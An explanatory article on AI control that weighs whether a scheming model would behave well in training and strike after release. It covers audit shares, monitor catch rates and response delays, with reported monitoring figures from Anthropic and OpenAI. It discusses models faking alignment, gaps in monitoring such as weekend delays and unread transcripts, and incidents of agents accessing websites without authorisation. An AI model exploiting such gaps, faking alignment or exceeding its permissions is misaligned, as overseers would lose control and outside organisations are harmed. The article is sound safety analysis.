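# Deployment scale and audit budgets in AI control

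## The argument that release brings more chances and less scrutiny

AI control is a branch of AI safety research on how a company can get useful work out of a capable AI model while limiting the damage the model could do if its aims turned out to be bad. Much of the work concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out a task by taking many steps in a computer system. Each step, such as running a command or sending a request, is an *action* (some company reports write "decision"). All the actions an agent takes on one task make up a *trajectory*, and the written record of a trajectory is a *transcript*.

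A widely used model may take billions of actions. Automated monitors can check all of them, but people can read only a tiny share. According to one argument, a model with hidden aims therefore has a reason to behave well until its release, when it will have more chances to do harm and fewer human readers per action. The opposite argument is that release exposes the model to heavier monitoring than training did, and that one detected attempt can end its chances to do harm.

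### Training, testing and use

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Much of an agent's training consists of scored practice tasks. An episode is roughly one attempt at a task, and training uses the scores to adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In evaluation, developers give the model tasks that measure its abilities or show how it behaves when it could misbehave, normally without changing the weights.

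In internal deployment, the company that made a model uses it for work such as programming and research, often before public release. In public deployment, customers use the model, and many copies with the same weights run at once on tasks the developer did not choose. These stages can overlap, because a company can keep training a released model on what it does for customers.

A *scheming model* is a model that behaves well while its developers are training or watching it so that it can later pursue aims they would reject. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether training could produce such models, defines the term more narrowly as a model that tries to score well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Words like "wants" and "expects" are common in this literature. Carlsmith ties them to the modest assumption that the system can usefully be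 described as making and carrying out plans based on a picture of the world.

### How a control protocol works

A *control protocol* is a set of rules for checking, blocking or reviewing what a model does, so that it can be used safely even if it is scheming. In the basic design, a *trusted monitor* gives each of the model's actions a suspicion score, and people examine the few that score highest. The trusted monitor is an AI model, usually weaker than the one it monitors, that the developers judge unlikely to be scheming. An examination by a person is called an *audit*, and automated checking is called monitoring. The *audit budget* is the number of audits that the available people can complete in a given period. Researchers look at how the monitor scores an honest model's harmless work and choose a cut-off for audits that keeps false alarms within the budget. They then test the protocol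 against a model that a separate team has built to attack it. An *online monitor* checks an action before it takes effect and can block it, while an *offline monitor* checks the record afterwards. *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (2026) traces the basic design to work by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2023.

Four more terms describe how well such a system covers what a model does. The *audit share* is the number of audits divided by the number of actions or transcripts from the same period. An *opportunity* is a situation in which the model could take a harmful action that would have a real effect. The *catch rate* is the probability that the monitors and audits together detect a given harmful action. The *response delay* is the time from a harmful action until its detection changes what the model can do.

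### Where the argument comes from

The theory behind the argument is older than the control protocols. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses a toy example to explain why a model might pretend to share its training objective. An agent moves on a 3×3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A quickly, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Training can replace that objective if the agent makes a wrong move, but only during the first two runs. An agent that knows all this does better by its own objective if it goes to A in the first two runs and to B in the other three. If it heads for B straight away, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once.

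Hubinger and colleagues derive three conditions for this kind of deceptive behaviour. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights. It must have some idea of what training selects for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training ends or because of something the model does. Without this expectation, the model gains nothing by behaving well temporarily.

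The paper qualifies the third condition in several ways. The condition concerns what the model expects, so a model that wrongly thought it was safe from modification could meet it. A developer who never stops training does not remove the condition if the model knows of another way to end the threat. An agent that cannot tell which run it is in would still do best to head for B some of the time, though some of those attempts would then happen in training, where the developers can respond to them. The paper also separates whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and it describes its analysis of how training would turn out as speculative.

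Two of the differences they list between training and deployment matter a great deal for oversight. Programmers may be able to correct perceived errors during training and testing but not afterwards, and good opportunities may exist in one setting but not the other. Whether either difference holds depends on how a company runs its model, which can't be determined from a theory of training.

Carlsmith examines what a would-be schemer would have to believe about its future for the pretence to be worthwhile. He concentrates on models that expect to benefit after they escape their developers' control, since a model content to survive into the next round of training is much less alarming. Such a model's goals have to last until escape is possible. He imagines a model that its developer continuously monitors and trains, and whose successor two generations later is the first able to escape. The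 earlier model's good behaviour helps its goals only if it can also influence its successors, or if they happen to have similar goals.

The attempt must also have a decent chance of success, and it must come soon enough. A model whose goal is to collect gold coins over the next six months gains nothing from an escape that is a year away. The amount of power the model would end up with also matters, since many other AIs might be competing for it. The model would weigh these factors against what it gives up by waiting. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can make a dozen now or take a small chance of making 10^70 later, and it waits. A model whose goal is only to make at least one paperclip would probably make the dozen.

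Carlsmith considers a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation, and has been through standard training on long real-world tasks. His overall estimate, which he says comes from his gut, is a probability of about 25% that such a model would be performing well in substantial part to gain power. His reasons for comfort include that training might keep changing the model's goals despite the pretence, and that the extra planning might hurt its scores. He also warns against using "deployment" to mean the point at which the threat of modification ends. He assumes that companies will keep monitoring a model, scoring samples of its work and updating its weights after customers have access to it.

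Ajeya Cotra draws a much sharper contrast between training and deployment in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a model in a laboratory setting, where people have tight control, and then deploys many copies of it, over which their control fades. She thinks punishing failed takeover attempts would probably make the model more patient. The story assumes that the company takes only the simplest precautions. Cotra says she does not necessarily think this is realistic, but adopts the assumption to make clear what better precautions would have to achieve.

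### The five premises

Put together, and applied to a model that takes billions of actions, these ideas yield the following argument:

1. People can audit only a tiny share of the actions that a released model takes.
2. Some harmful actions would therefore pass both the monitor and the audits.
3. A few undetected successes would be enough for the model's purpose.
4. The prospect of later discovery would not deter the model.
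5. Training offered the model fewer real opportunities, or its developers watched it more closely there.

The conclusion is that a scheming model has reason to behave well in training and wait.

The first three premises resemble a problem that Carlsmith calls oversight scarcity in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. A check may be too expensive to run on everything, and checking a sample does not help much if the model needs only a few actions to cause harm. If people read one action in a thousand, chosen at random, and a harmful plan takes three actions, the chance that they read none of the three is 0.999³, or about 99.7%.

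But a control protocol does not rely on random reading, so the "therefore" in premise 2 skips a step. The monitor scores every action. A harmful action passes only if its score is too low to trigger an audit, or if a person reads it and does not recognise the harm. Carlsmith regards the second failure as more basic than scarcity, since a sufficiently advanced model might act in ways that people could not recognise as dangerous even while looking at them. If he is right, a larger audit budget would not prevent that failure.

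Premise 3 is plausible for a model that gets a copy of itself running on its developer's computers, outside the developer's control, but doubtful for a model that sabotages safety research. Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI control, contrasts these cases in *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*. The first model might need to succeed only once. The second has to act more often, although each act may bring a lighter penalty.

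Premise 4 holds only where the response delay is longer than the time the model needs to carry out its plan. Carlsmith calls this delay oversight latency. A check can work perfectly and still come after the damage. A model that achieves its goal before anyone responds loses nothing by being discovered later, but if its plan needs months of continued access, discovery in the second month ends the plan.

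Premise 5 makes two claims, joined by an "or", that need different evidence. There is a good argument for the claim that release brings more opportunities. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which rogue behaviour could actually succeed. He argues that developers cannot safely test what a model does with a catastrophically dangerous option, because the test would have to make the option real, and he treats this as the most fundamental problem in shaping a model's motives. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Redwood Research likewise expects deployed models to have far more resources and opportunities, including more computing power and more room for politicking. The claim that release brings less scrutiny has much weaker support. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that by the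 spring of 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was receiving new training environments faster than it could vet them.

The argument concerns what a scheming model would have reason to do. It doesn't establish that any such model exists, or that one would ever stop waiting and act. Redwood Research distinguishes models that fake good behaviour in training from models that at some point take serious action to gain power over their developers. It tentatively guesses that, for models well beyond today's, about 60% of the first group would never belong to the second. Training directly rewards the pretence but doesn't reward judging correctly when to drop it, so an overcautious model may behave well for as long as it is in use. Redwood also guesses that about half of the models that do act against their developers would not have been faking in training, since their aims might have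 changed later. The argument's comparison between training and release would not apply to those models.

### The case that release favours the overseers

A reader can accept premise 1 in full and still reject the conclusion. An episode in a closed practice environment can do little harm outside it, whereas an agent working for a customer can delete real files, so a company has good reason to spend more of its monitoring on live use than on training. Automated review also costs much less than human review. Carlsmith, who named the problem of scarcity, thinks that for trusted automated review, scarcity and latency depend largely on how much computing power a company devotes to them. He calls these a "less fundamental barrier" than the other problems of oversight, though he grants that competition may discourage companies from checking everything in depth.

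A harmful action that no one notices today stays in the transcript, which a better monitor can read next year. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January in this way, then searched roughly 481 million stored transcripts for more. A response delayed by seven months would be useless against a harm that is complete within an hour, but it could still help against a slower plan, and a model cannot easily rely on a record staying unread.

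Most importantly, catching one copy of a released model misbehaving is evidence against every other copy, because they all share the same weights. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* argues that catching a model trying to escape puts the schemer at a substantial disadvantage, most obviously because its developers then know what they are dealing with. This holds even if the company feels unable to withdraw the model. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* estimates that if the company kept using the model with much the same controls, and made good use of every attempt it caught, it would add only one to five times the risk it had already run before the first detection. After 10 to 1,000 caught attempts, the developers would probably have enough data to deal with most of the risk from escapes. These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but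 it is clear enough that an attempt by any copy puts the prospects of all the copies at risk.

Scale also works against the model by giving overseers more chances to catch it. A fault that occurs once in a million actions will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand, but it will appear about a thousand times in a billion actions, and the overseers need to notice only one instance. This argument is stronger for a model that misbehaves at a steady rate than for one that carefully picks a single moment, which is why premise 3 matters so much to the dispute.

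The opponents can even use Hubinger and colleagues' theory, in which a model waits for the threat of modification to end, to support their case. If companies keep monitoring after release, save the transcripts and can retrain or withdraw every copy, release does not end the threat, and a model with accurate expectations has no special reason to treat release as the moment to act.

### Few audits and many opportunities

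Much of the argument's appeal comes from conflating two claims, that people read very little of what a released model does and that the model has many opportunities. Either can be true without the other. Suppose two firms each have enough staff to complete 1,000 audits a month.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per month | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Audits per month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Audit share | 0.1% | 10% |
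| Actions that are opportunities | 5 | 2,000 |
| Opportunities left unread if audits are random | about 5 | about 1,800 |

Firm A's agents sort documents on computers with no outside connection, and almost nothing they could do would hurt anyone. Firm B's agents can move customers' money. Firm B's audit share is a hundred times higher than Firm A's, yet Firm B leaves about 360 times as many opportunities unread. Giving Firm A's agents ten times as much of the same sorting would reduce its audit share to 0.01% but might not change the number of opportunities. Connecting those agents to a payment system for an afternoon could raise the number of opportunities into the hundreds without changing the audit share.

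A firm's catch rate can differ greatly from its audit share. Suppose Firm A uses a trusted monitor to score actions and audits the 1,000 with the highest scores, which are 0.1% of the total. If a harmful action has a 90% chance of being among them and the auditors always recognise it, the catch rate is 90%. Firm B has no monitor and audits a random 10% of actions, so its catch rate cannot exceed 10%, however good its auditors are. A scheming model would therefore do better at Firm B, even though people there read a far larger share of its work.

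## How much of the activity of deployed agents a person reads

Firm A and Firm B are invented, but Anthropic has published enough about its own agents to roughly estimate a real audit share. The figures come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 public post about how the company uses and oversees AI in its own research. They cover internal deployment, while premise 1 is about a released model, so they test the premise only indirectly.

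### From a billion decisions to fifty cases

More than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. In August they made over 1 billion decisions, the company's word for actions. An online monitor checked all of them and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), blocked about one in 47,000. That is roughly 21,000 in the month, or about 700 a day. The monitor can block an action without a person reading it, so these blocks don't count as audits.

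An offline monitor then checked the transcripts and flagged between one and two in every 1,000. Anthropic put the total flagged at roughly 100,000 a week. About 50 cases a week went to human reviewers.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked by the online monitor | over 1 billion in August | all |
| Actions blocked | about 21,000 in August (arithmetic) | 1 in 47,000 actions |
| Transcripts flagged by the offline monitor | roughly 100,000 a week | 1 to 2 in 1,000 transcripts |
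| Cases passed to people | about 50 a week | 1 in 1 to 2 million transcripts (arithmetic) |

The audit share in the last row is calculated from Anthropic's numbers. If 100,000 transcripts are 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, the agents produced between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. Fifty cases are therefore one for every 1 to 2 million transcripts.

This estimate could be too low. A case might include more than one transcript, and if each had ten, people would be reading one transcript in 100,000 to 200,000. The employee who set a task may also follow its progress without opening a case, and colleagues may review the resulting code. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so people there evidently do a lot of it. But someone reviewing code sees the finished change and may never look at the steps the agent took to produce it. Even if the estimate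 were too low by a factor of 100, people would still be reading no more than one in 10,000 of this platform's transcripts.

The counts of actions and transcripts are hard to reconcile. At 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, there would have been 220 to 440 million in August. One billion actions spread over that many transcripts is between two and five actions each, which is implausibly few for agents doing research and engineering. The number of actions looks reasonable by itself, since 30,000 agents running around the clock would each have acted about once every 80 seconds. At that pace, a typical transcript would cover only three to six minutes of work.

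The two counts most likely cover different activity. The mismatch could arise because the offline monitor also checks transcripts from systems other than the main platform, or because agents hand parts of a task to other agents, so that one task produces many short transcripts. Dividing the 50 cases by the billion actions therefore doesn't give a reliable audit share. The estimate of one in one to two million avoids this problem by using only the transcript figures, but it assumes that the 50 cases came from the transcripts the offline monitor flagged.

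Coverage also varies within the company. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes Anthropic's August risk report, which uses data up to 15 July. Some internal traffic received only sampled review, at a rate of 0.2%, so even an automated offline check would cover just one in 500 of those transcripts. The complete coverage in the September figures applies only to the online monitor on the main platform, not to everything Anthropic's models do.

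Anthropic proposes to track oversight by how much agent activity it monitors, how long review takes and how often monitors flag something, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. None of these measures is the audit share, because a company could monitor all activity, review it quickly and flag very little while its staff read almost none of it.

These figures may soon be out of date. On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised another report within weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it will cover the speed of AI progress inside the company and new steps on safety and security. He did not specifically promise new monitoring counts.

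### Whether the monitors are trusted monitors

Diario TI reports that Anthropic's offline monitors are weaker than the models they check, which is one of the usual features of a trusted monitor. This is some reason to trust them, because a less capable model is less able to plan and keep up a long deception. But Anthropic would still need grounds for thinking that these particular models are not scheming, and separate grounds for the online monitor if that is a different model. Until Anthropic makes that case, "weaker monitor" is a safer description than "trusted monitor".

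The difference affects how reassuring the figures are. If the offline monitor were itself scheming and shared aims with the agents it checked, its flags would be a poor guide to where the harm was. So would the 50 cases, because people receive only what the automated stages pass on. Reading a few transcripts chosen without the monitor's help would provide some independent evidence.

### Automatic review at OpenAI

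OpenAI has published a breakdown of actions rather than transcripts for its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Under manual approval, it must stop and ask the user before doing anything outside those limits, such as connecting to a network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a system that sends these requests to a second AI agent instead.

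In an illustration of 10,000 Codex actions in internal use, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. An automatic reviewer examines the other 720, approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. These ratios depend on the task, the computing environment and the sandbox settings.

So the user has to consider three actions in 10,000, compared with 720 (7.2%) under manual approval. That is 240 times fewer, and the company's general figure is roughly 200 times fewer stops. But the 7.2% probably overstates how much checking people did. Trębacz and colleagues say that users sometimes approved commands without fully understanding them, because they were tired or lacked expertise, and that frustrated users switched to a mode with no sandbox at all.

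In this illustration, the reviewer denies about one action in 1,400, about 33 times the rate at which Anthropic's online monitor blocks actions. This difference doesn't mean that OpenAI is stricter, because Codex's reviewer checks every request to cross a fixed boundary, including mundane ones, and the agent often responds to a denial by trying another solution. Anthropic's monitor may also have a different purpose and cut-off.

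A Codex user sees one proposed action and knows what the task was for, whereas the staff who receive Anthropic's 50 cases presumably look for misbehaviour across many tasks. If three in 10,000 of a billion monthly actions required an answer from a user, users would handle 300,000 requests a month, far more than any central team could. The number of people available to answer grows with the number of users, so heavier use doesn't necessarily mean each request gets less attention. But a user has no particular reason to notice that an odd request resembles one that another user received last week.

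Codex's reviewer is an online monitor. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on artificial examples of an agent going beyond what its user wanted, and it correctly denied 90.3% of them. But they say it should not be understood as protection against scheming. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox, which in the illustration leaves out 92.8% of actions, and they call for other kinds of monitoring alongside it. They also report that more powerful models make better reviewers. This makes it harder to choose a trusted monitor, because the models best at spotting risks may also be the hardest to rule out as schemers.

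### What limits the audit budget

OpenAI has more old records than people can read. The company began reviewing them after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), the records come to about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), and the review costs more than $500,000 a day, which is at least $15 million a month.

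OpenAI calculated that one person reading 240 words a minute without sleep would need about 66 million years to read all the records if they were English text. The Egyptian news site elbalad.news' *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها* reports this figure and says that the company uses AI tools to search the data. A thousand people each reading for 1,800 hours a year would get through only about one part in 320,000 of the records annually. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much reading is needed, since a person investigating a website break-in can skip most of a log, but it shows that people have to rely on a machine to find the parts to read.

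Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, reports that the activity in question happened during training and testing, so most of this money does not pay for oversight of customers' agents. The review still shows what it costs to look back through agent records.

According to OpenAI, human checking of a suspicious record takes between 45 minutes and several days, so the audit budget is very uncertain even when the number of staff is known. Ten people working 40 hours a week could complete about 530 audits at 45 minutes each, but only 16 or 17 if each took three eight-hour days. At those rates, Anthropic's 50 cases a week could be work for one person or for thirty, so the number of cases is a poor measure of the effort spent on them.

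In one of the slower cases, OpenAI discovered on 29 September that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website without authorisation in June, including historical bushfire data that was not public. Bot Mutiny reports that the company told the state government after a 48-hour review. More staff might have shortened that human review, but would have done little about the roughly three months the search took to reach the record.

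The review was still going in early October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations and expected the work to take months. The company was checking the records month by month and expected to find more cases. A notice did not necessarily mean that an organisation had lost private information, since OpenAI also sent notices where an agent's activity might have exposed a security weakness.

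False alarms take up much of reviewers' time. Suppose ten of Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags were harmful. Someone picking flags at random would read about 10,000 transcripts for every harmful one, and would probably be less alert by the end. Computer security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They point out that an AI agent's alerts may also require specialist judgement. If a bank's agent turns away a customer, for example, the reviewer has to work out whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

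A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but also discards some genuine cases. Companies try to ease this trade-off by starting with checks that use few resources and running more demanding ones later. OpenAI described its current system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), the first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network records before the system alerts a person.

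OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. People read activity from this sample only if the later stages pass it on, so 5% is not the share that people audit. Internal Codex traffic and the training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Diario TI reports that, outside those training runs, OpenAI's alerts to staff operate only in working hours.

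Record-keeping costs money before any review begins. An agent that helps a bank take on new customers may call a model many times, use several tools and exchange messages with other agents. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping and processing every detail becomes impractical at scale, and that the records may be spread across companies that don't share them. They recommend keeping useful logs rather than every reasoning step, with heavier monitoring where the stakes are high. Their advice is sensible for a bank with a limited budget, but it weakens the argument that a better monitor could later find old harm in stored logs, because the monitor can't examine steps that nobody recorded.

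Privacy also limits how much a company can audit, because it may have the staff and the logs but no right to let an employee browse a customer's medical or financial records. Srikumar and Nguyen want logging systems to include rules from the start on what companies record, who can see it and how long they keep it. Such rules matter less for Anthropic's internal platform, where the company's agents work on its own projects. The share of activity audited is therefore probably lower for customers' use than for internal use, or at least harder to raise by spending more. That makes premise 1 more likely to hold for released models, though the internal figures cannot be used to estimate the size of the difference.

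### Needed oversight and achieved oversight

A small audit share is worrying only if the unread activity needed a person's attention. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

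The definition has no agreed unit, so nobody can use it to calculate a gap from Anthropic's numbers. The paper focuses on whether the need is rising or falling, partly because people disagree about how much research speed or money to give up for safety. It also distinguishes the oversight a company achieves from the oversight it is capable of. A company might have enough experts and good tools but choose not to use them because of the cost. Fifty audits a week could be the most a team can manage, or just the number its managers decided to pay for.

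Automation could narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave far more detailed records of their work than people do, and companies can monitor them continuously in ways that would be unacceptable for human employees. Automation could also give researchers more time for oversight, although Chan and colleagues note that researchers might use that time to advance the models' abilities instead. But agents also produce more code and experiments for people to check, and a company that needs fewer researchers may lose the people who understand its systems well enough to notice an error. In 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the amount of AI-written code was already outgrowing what people could thoroughly oversee.

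As with Firm A, the audit share can fall because agents do more harmless work, which doesn't widen the gap. New permissions can widen it even if the share stays the same. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record what their agents have permission to do, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how researchers spend their time. Those records would be more informative about the gap than the number of transcripts.

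### Whether fifty cases could be enough

A defender of Anthropic's arrangement could say, almost certainly correctly, that 50 well-chosen cases are more useful than a much larger random sample. Suppose ten of 100 million transcripts in a week contain serious harm. If people read 50 at random, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is about 1 in 200,000. Now suppose the offline monitor flags 100,000 transcripts, including five of the ten. Reading 50 of the flagged transcripts at random makes the chance 500 times higher, but it is still only about 1 in 400.

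Catching harm therefore depends mostly on the step that selects which flagged transcripts people read. If each case contains one transcript, this step leaves out about 1,999 of every 2,000. If it reliably puts the worst transcripts among the 50, a small team could catch most of the harm that the offline monitor flags, provided that its members recognise it when they read it. If it doesn't, the monitor's success is largely wasted. The figures of 100,000 and 50 don't show which of these happens.

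Anthropic could test this by placing transcripts with known harmful actions among the flagged ones and counting how many reach people. The examples would have to resemble the harms that matter, because a selection step that finds obvious sabotage may still be bad at finding subtle sabotage. People could also read a random sample of the flagged transcripts that never became cases. If they found several serious ones, that would be strong evidence that the selection was failing or that the audit budget was too small. Finding none in a small sample would be weaker evidence that both were adequate, because the sample could easily miss a rare failure.

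It would also help to publish the number of cases regularly, even without details of the cases, because a single week's figures can't show what determines that number. If it stays near 50 when the number of flags doubles, the limit is probably the time people have. If it rises with the amount of serious misbehaviour, people are more likely to be choosing cases based on the evidence.

When a company learns of an incident in some other way, such as a report of harm from an outside organisation, it can check whether its monitors flagged the transcript at the time and whether anyone read it. Chan and colleagues propose retrospective checks on how well oversight worked, but rate them as the most demanding of their oversight measures for a company to carry out. OpenAI has replayed the Hugging Face incident with its newer monitors, and NDTV Profit reports that they detected the suspicious behaviour.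 But OpenAI had strengthened those monitors after the incident, so this result was to be expected. An incident that was not used in designing the monitors would be a better test.

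## From the audit share to the chance of being caught

The audit share shows how much people read, but a scheming model's prospects depend on the catch rate. Three numbers determine the catch rate, *d*. The monitor catches a share *r* of harmful actions. People audit a random fraction *q* of what the monitor lets through. An auditor who reads a harmful action recognises it with probability *a*. Together these give:

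*d* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*qa*

1 − *r* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor misses. Multiplying it by *q* gives the share that the monitor misses but people read, and multiplying that result by *a* gives the share that people also recognise as harmful.

### What random audits add

If a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, auditors never make a mistake, and *q* is one in a million, the human term is 0.1 × 0.000001 × 1, or one in ten million. The catch rate rises from 0.9 to 0.9000001, so the audits make no practical difference for any single action. Raising it to 0.91 by random reading would require a *q* of 10%, which is about five million audits a week at 50 million transcripts a week, the lower estimate for Anthropic's agents. Improving the monitor by one percentage point would raise the catch rate by the same amount.

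Even one in a million may be too high for Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that flagged transcripts go to further automated review, and that people receive only the highest-priority cases. The automated stages choose those cases, so they contribute to *r*. If Anthropic's staff audited the same number of transcripts at random, *q* would be one in a million.

Premise 2, that some harmful actions would pass both the monitor and the audits, is true whenever *d* is below 1. How many would pass depends almost entirely on *r*, which is harder to measure than a monitor's flag rate. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that companies test their offline monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. After the monitor flags one of these, later filters can discard the flag or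 a reviewer can dismiss it. If a monitor reads every transcript and flags 95% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of what reaches them, then *r* is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68%.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, asks companies to publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers and the share that reviewers then escalate. It found that Anthropic had published how often its monitors flag such attacks but not how often the attacks reach a human reviewer. OpenAI had reported that its monitor flagged everything its employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Outsiders therefore can't calculate either company's catch rate, so the examples below use a round figure of 0.9.

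### Three outcomes from the same catch rate

If a model makes ten attempts at harm and each independently has a 90% chance of being detected, the probability that the overseers detect all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The probability that at least one goes undetected is therefore about 65%. With 50 attempts it is over 99%, which is why scale looks so dangerous.

The same ten attempts would also almost certainly expose the model, because the probability that all ten escape detection is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The overseers will very probably miss at least one attempt and almost certainly catch at least one, so what they do after the first catch matters most.

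If the first detection stops every copy of the model at once, the expected number of undetected successes is about 0.11. The model gets at least one only if its first attempt passes, with probability 0.1, at least two only if its first two attempts both pass, with probability 0.01, and so on. The expected number is the sum of these probabilities, 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + ..., which equals (1 − *d*)/*d*. A billion further opportunities would not change this, because the model could not use them after being detected.

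The result depends heavily on the catch rate, *d*. The expected number is 1 if *d* is 50%, 9 if it is 10% and 99 if it is 1%. Premise 3, that a few undetected successes would be enough, is much more worrying for a company that catches 1% of attempts than for one that catches 90%.

Now let the model's copies make 1,000 attempts within the response delay, before any detection can change what they are able to do. On average, 100 go undetected, and the number will usually be between 80 and 120. More generally, if *m* further attempts begin between the first detected attempt and the response to it, the expected number of undetected successes is

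(1 − *d*)/*d* + (1 − *d*)*m*

As long as each attempt has an independent chance of detection, scale matters mainly through *m*, which grows when more copies work in parallel or the company takes longer to respond. The total number of actions the model will ever take does not appear in this formula. When *m* is large, cutting the response delay to a tenth has about the same effect as raising the catch rate from 90% to 99%, since either change reduces 100 undetected successes to about ten.

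Attempts that are detected can also do harm if they are detected only after they succeed. If all the detection in the last example were offline, all 1,000 attempts would succeed, though the company would know about 900 of them and might be able to repair some of the damage. If an online monitor blocked 90% of the attempts instead, only 100 would succeed. The catch rate is 90% in both cases, so it isn't enough to show how many attempts succeed.

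### How long a response takes

The assumption that the first detection stops everything doesn't match how monitors normally work. Anthropic's online monitor blocked about 21,000 actions in August, and the company's agents evidently kept working. A company can't withdraw a model every time it blocks a command, because most of those commands may be harmless or simple mistakes. Somebody has to conclude that a particular action is serious evidence about the model, and the response delay includes the time that takes.

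In August 2026, OpenAI set a time limit for part of this process. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new monitoring tools should alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The teams must then pause the training run or evaluation unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so a slow or difficult investigation doesn't delay the pause.

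OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by scored practice) and evaluations that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as its Sol model. It later extended the monitoring to all tool use by Astra, a newer model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it checks, so responding quickly across all activity takes a lot of extra computing power. The rule also covers pausing one activity, but stopping all of a model's copies, including those working for customers, would be a much larger decision and might take longer.

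An earlier OpenAI system, for internal coding agents, reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to IT Brief Australia. On a six-hour task, a harmful action in the first minute could therefore go unreviewed for about six and a half hours. OpenAI acknowledged that a shorter delay would make the system more useful for security and might eventually allow it to check actions before they take place.

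Some real incidents ended quickly. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model. OpenAI says the institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it, though the response delay would also include any time before detection. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data about users and the company for two hours before anyone caught it. But OpenAI took about three months to discover that its agents had accessed the New South Wales website, and Anthropic found its January incident in August.

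The effect of these differences is easiest to see at a fixed rate of attempts. Anthropic's billion actions in August averaged about 1.3 million an hour. The table assumes, for illustration, that one action in a million is an attempt at harm and that the catch rate is 90%.

| Response delay | Attempts during the delay | Undetected attempts during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, as under OpenAI's limits | 1.3 | 0.13 |
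| 63 hours, from 6 pm on Friday to 9 am on Monday | 85 | 8.5 |
| Three months | 2,900 | 290 |

The weekend matters because OpenAI's alerts to staff operated only in working hours, except in the training of its most advanced models. Running a hundred times as many agents would raise each figure a hundredfold unless the company also responded a hundred times faster. Replacing a weekend's delay with an automatic pause could plausibly achieve that, but a company that still waits for a person's judgement would struggle to cut its response time from an hour to 36 seconds.

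### Finding missed harm by random reading

A company might hope that people will find what its monitors miss. Suppose agents produce 50 million transcripts a week and 1,000 harmful ones get past the monitors. Staff read a random fraction *q* of all the transcripts and always recognise harm. The probability that they read none of the 1,000 is (1 − *q*)^1000. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be at most 0.05, so *q* must be at least about 0.3%.

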